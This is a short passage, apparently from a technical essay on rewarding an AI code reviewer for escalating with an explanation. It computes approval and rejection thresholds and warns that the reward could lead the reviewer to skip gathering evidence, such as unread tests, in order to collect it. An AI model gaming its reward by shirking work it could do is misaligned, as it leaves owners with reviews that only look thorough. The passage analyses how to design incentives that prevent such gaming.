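The owner's losses can determine the size of the reward. If naming a gap saves the engineer enough time to reduce the loss per escalation from 1 to 0.4, a verified explanation should earn 0.6 and a bare abstention 0. The thresholds then rise to 0.96 for approvals and 0.8 for rejections, which is correct because the owner now loses less from each escalation.

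A reward of 0.6 also weakens the incentive to look for evidence. In the unread-tests example, it would reduce the gain from reading the tests from 0.66 to 0.12. The reviewer should therefore earn the reward only when it could not have obtained the missing evidence itself, which a program can check against a record of the available files and tools.
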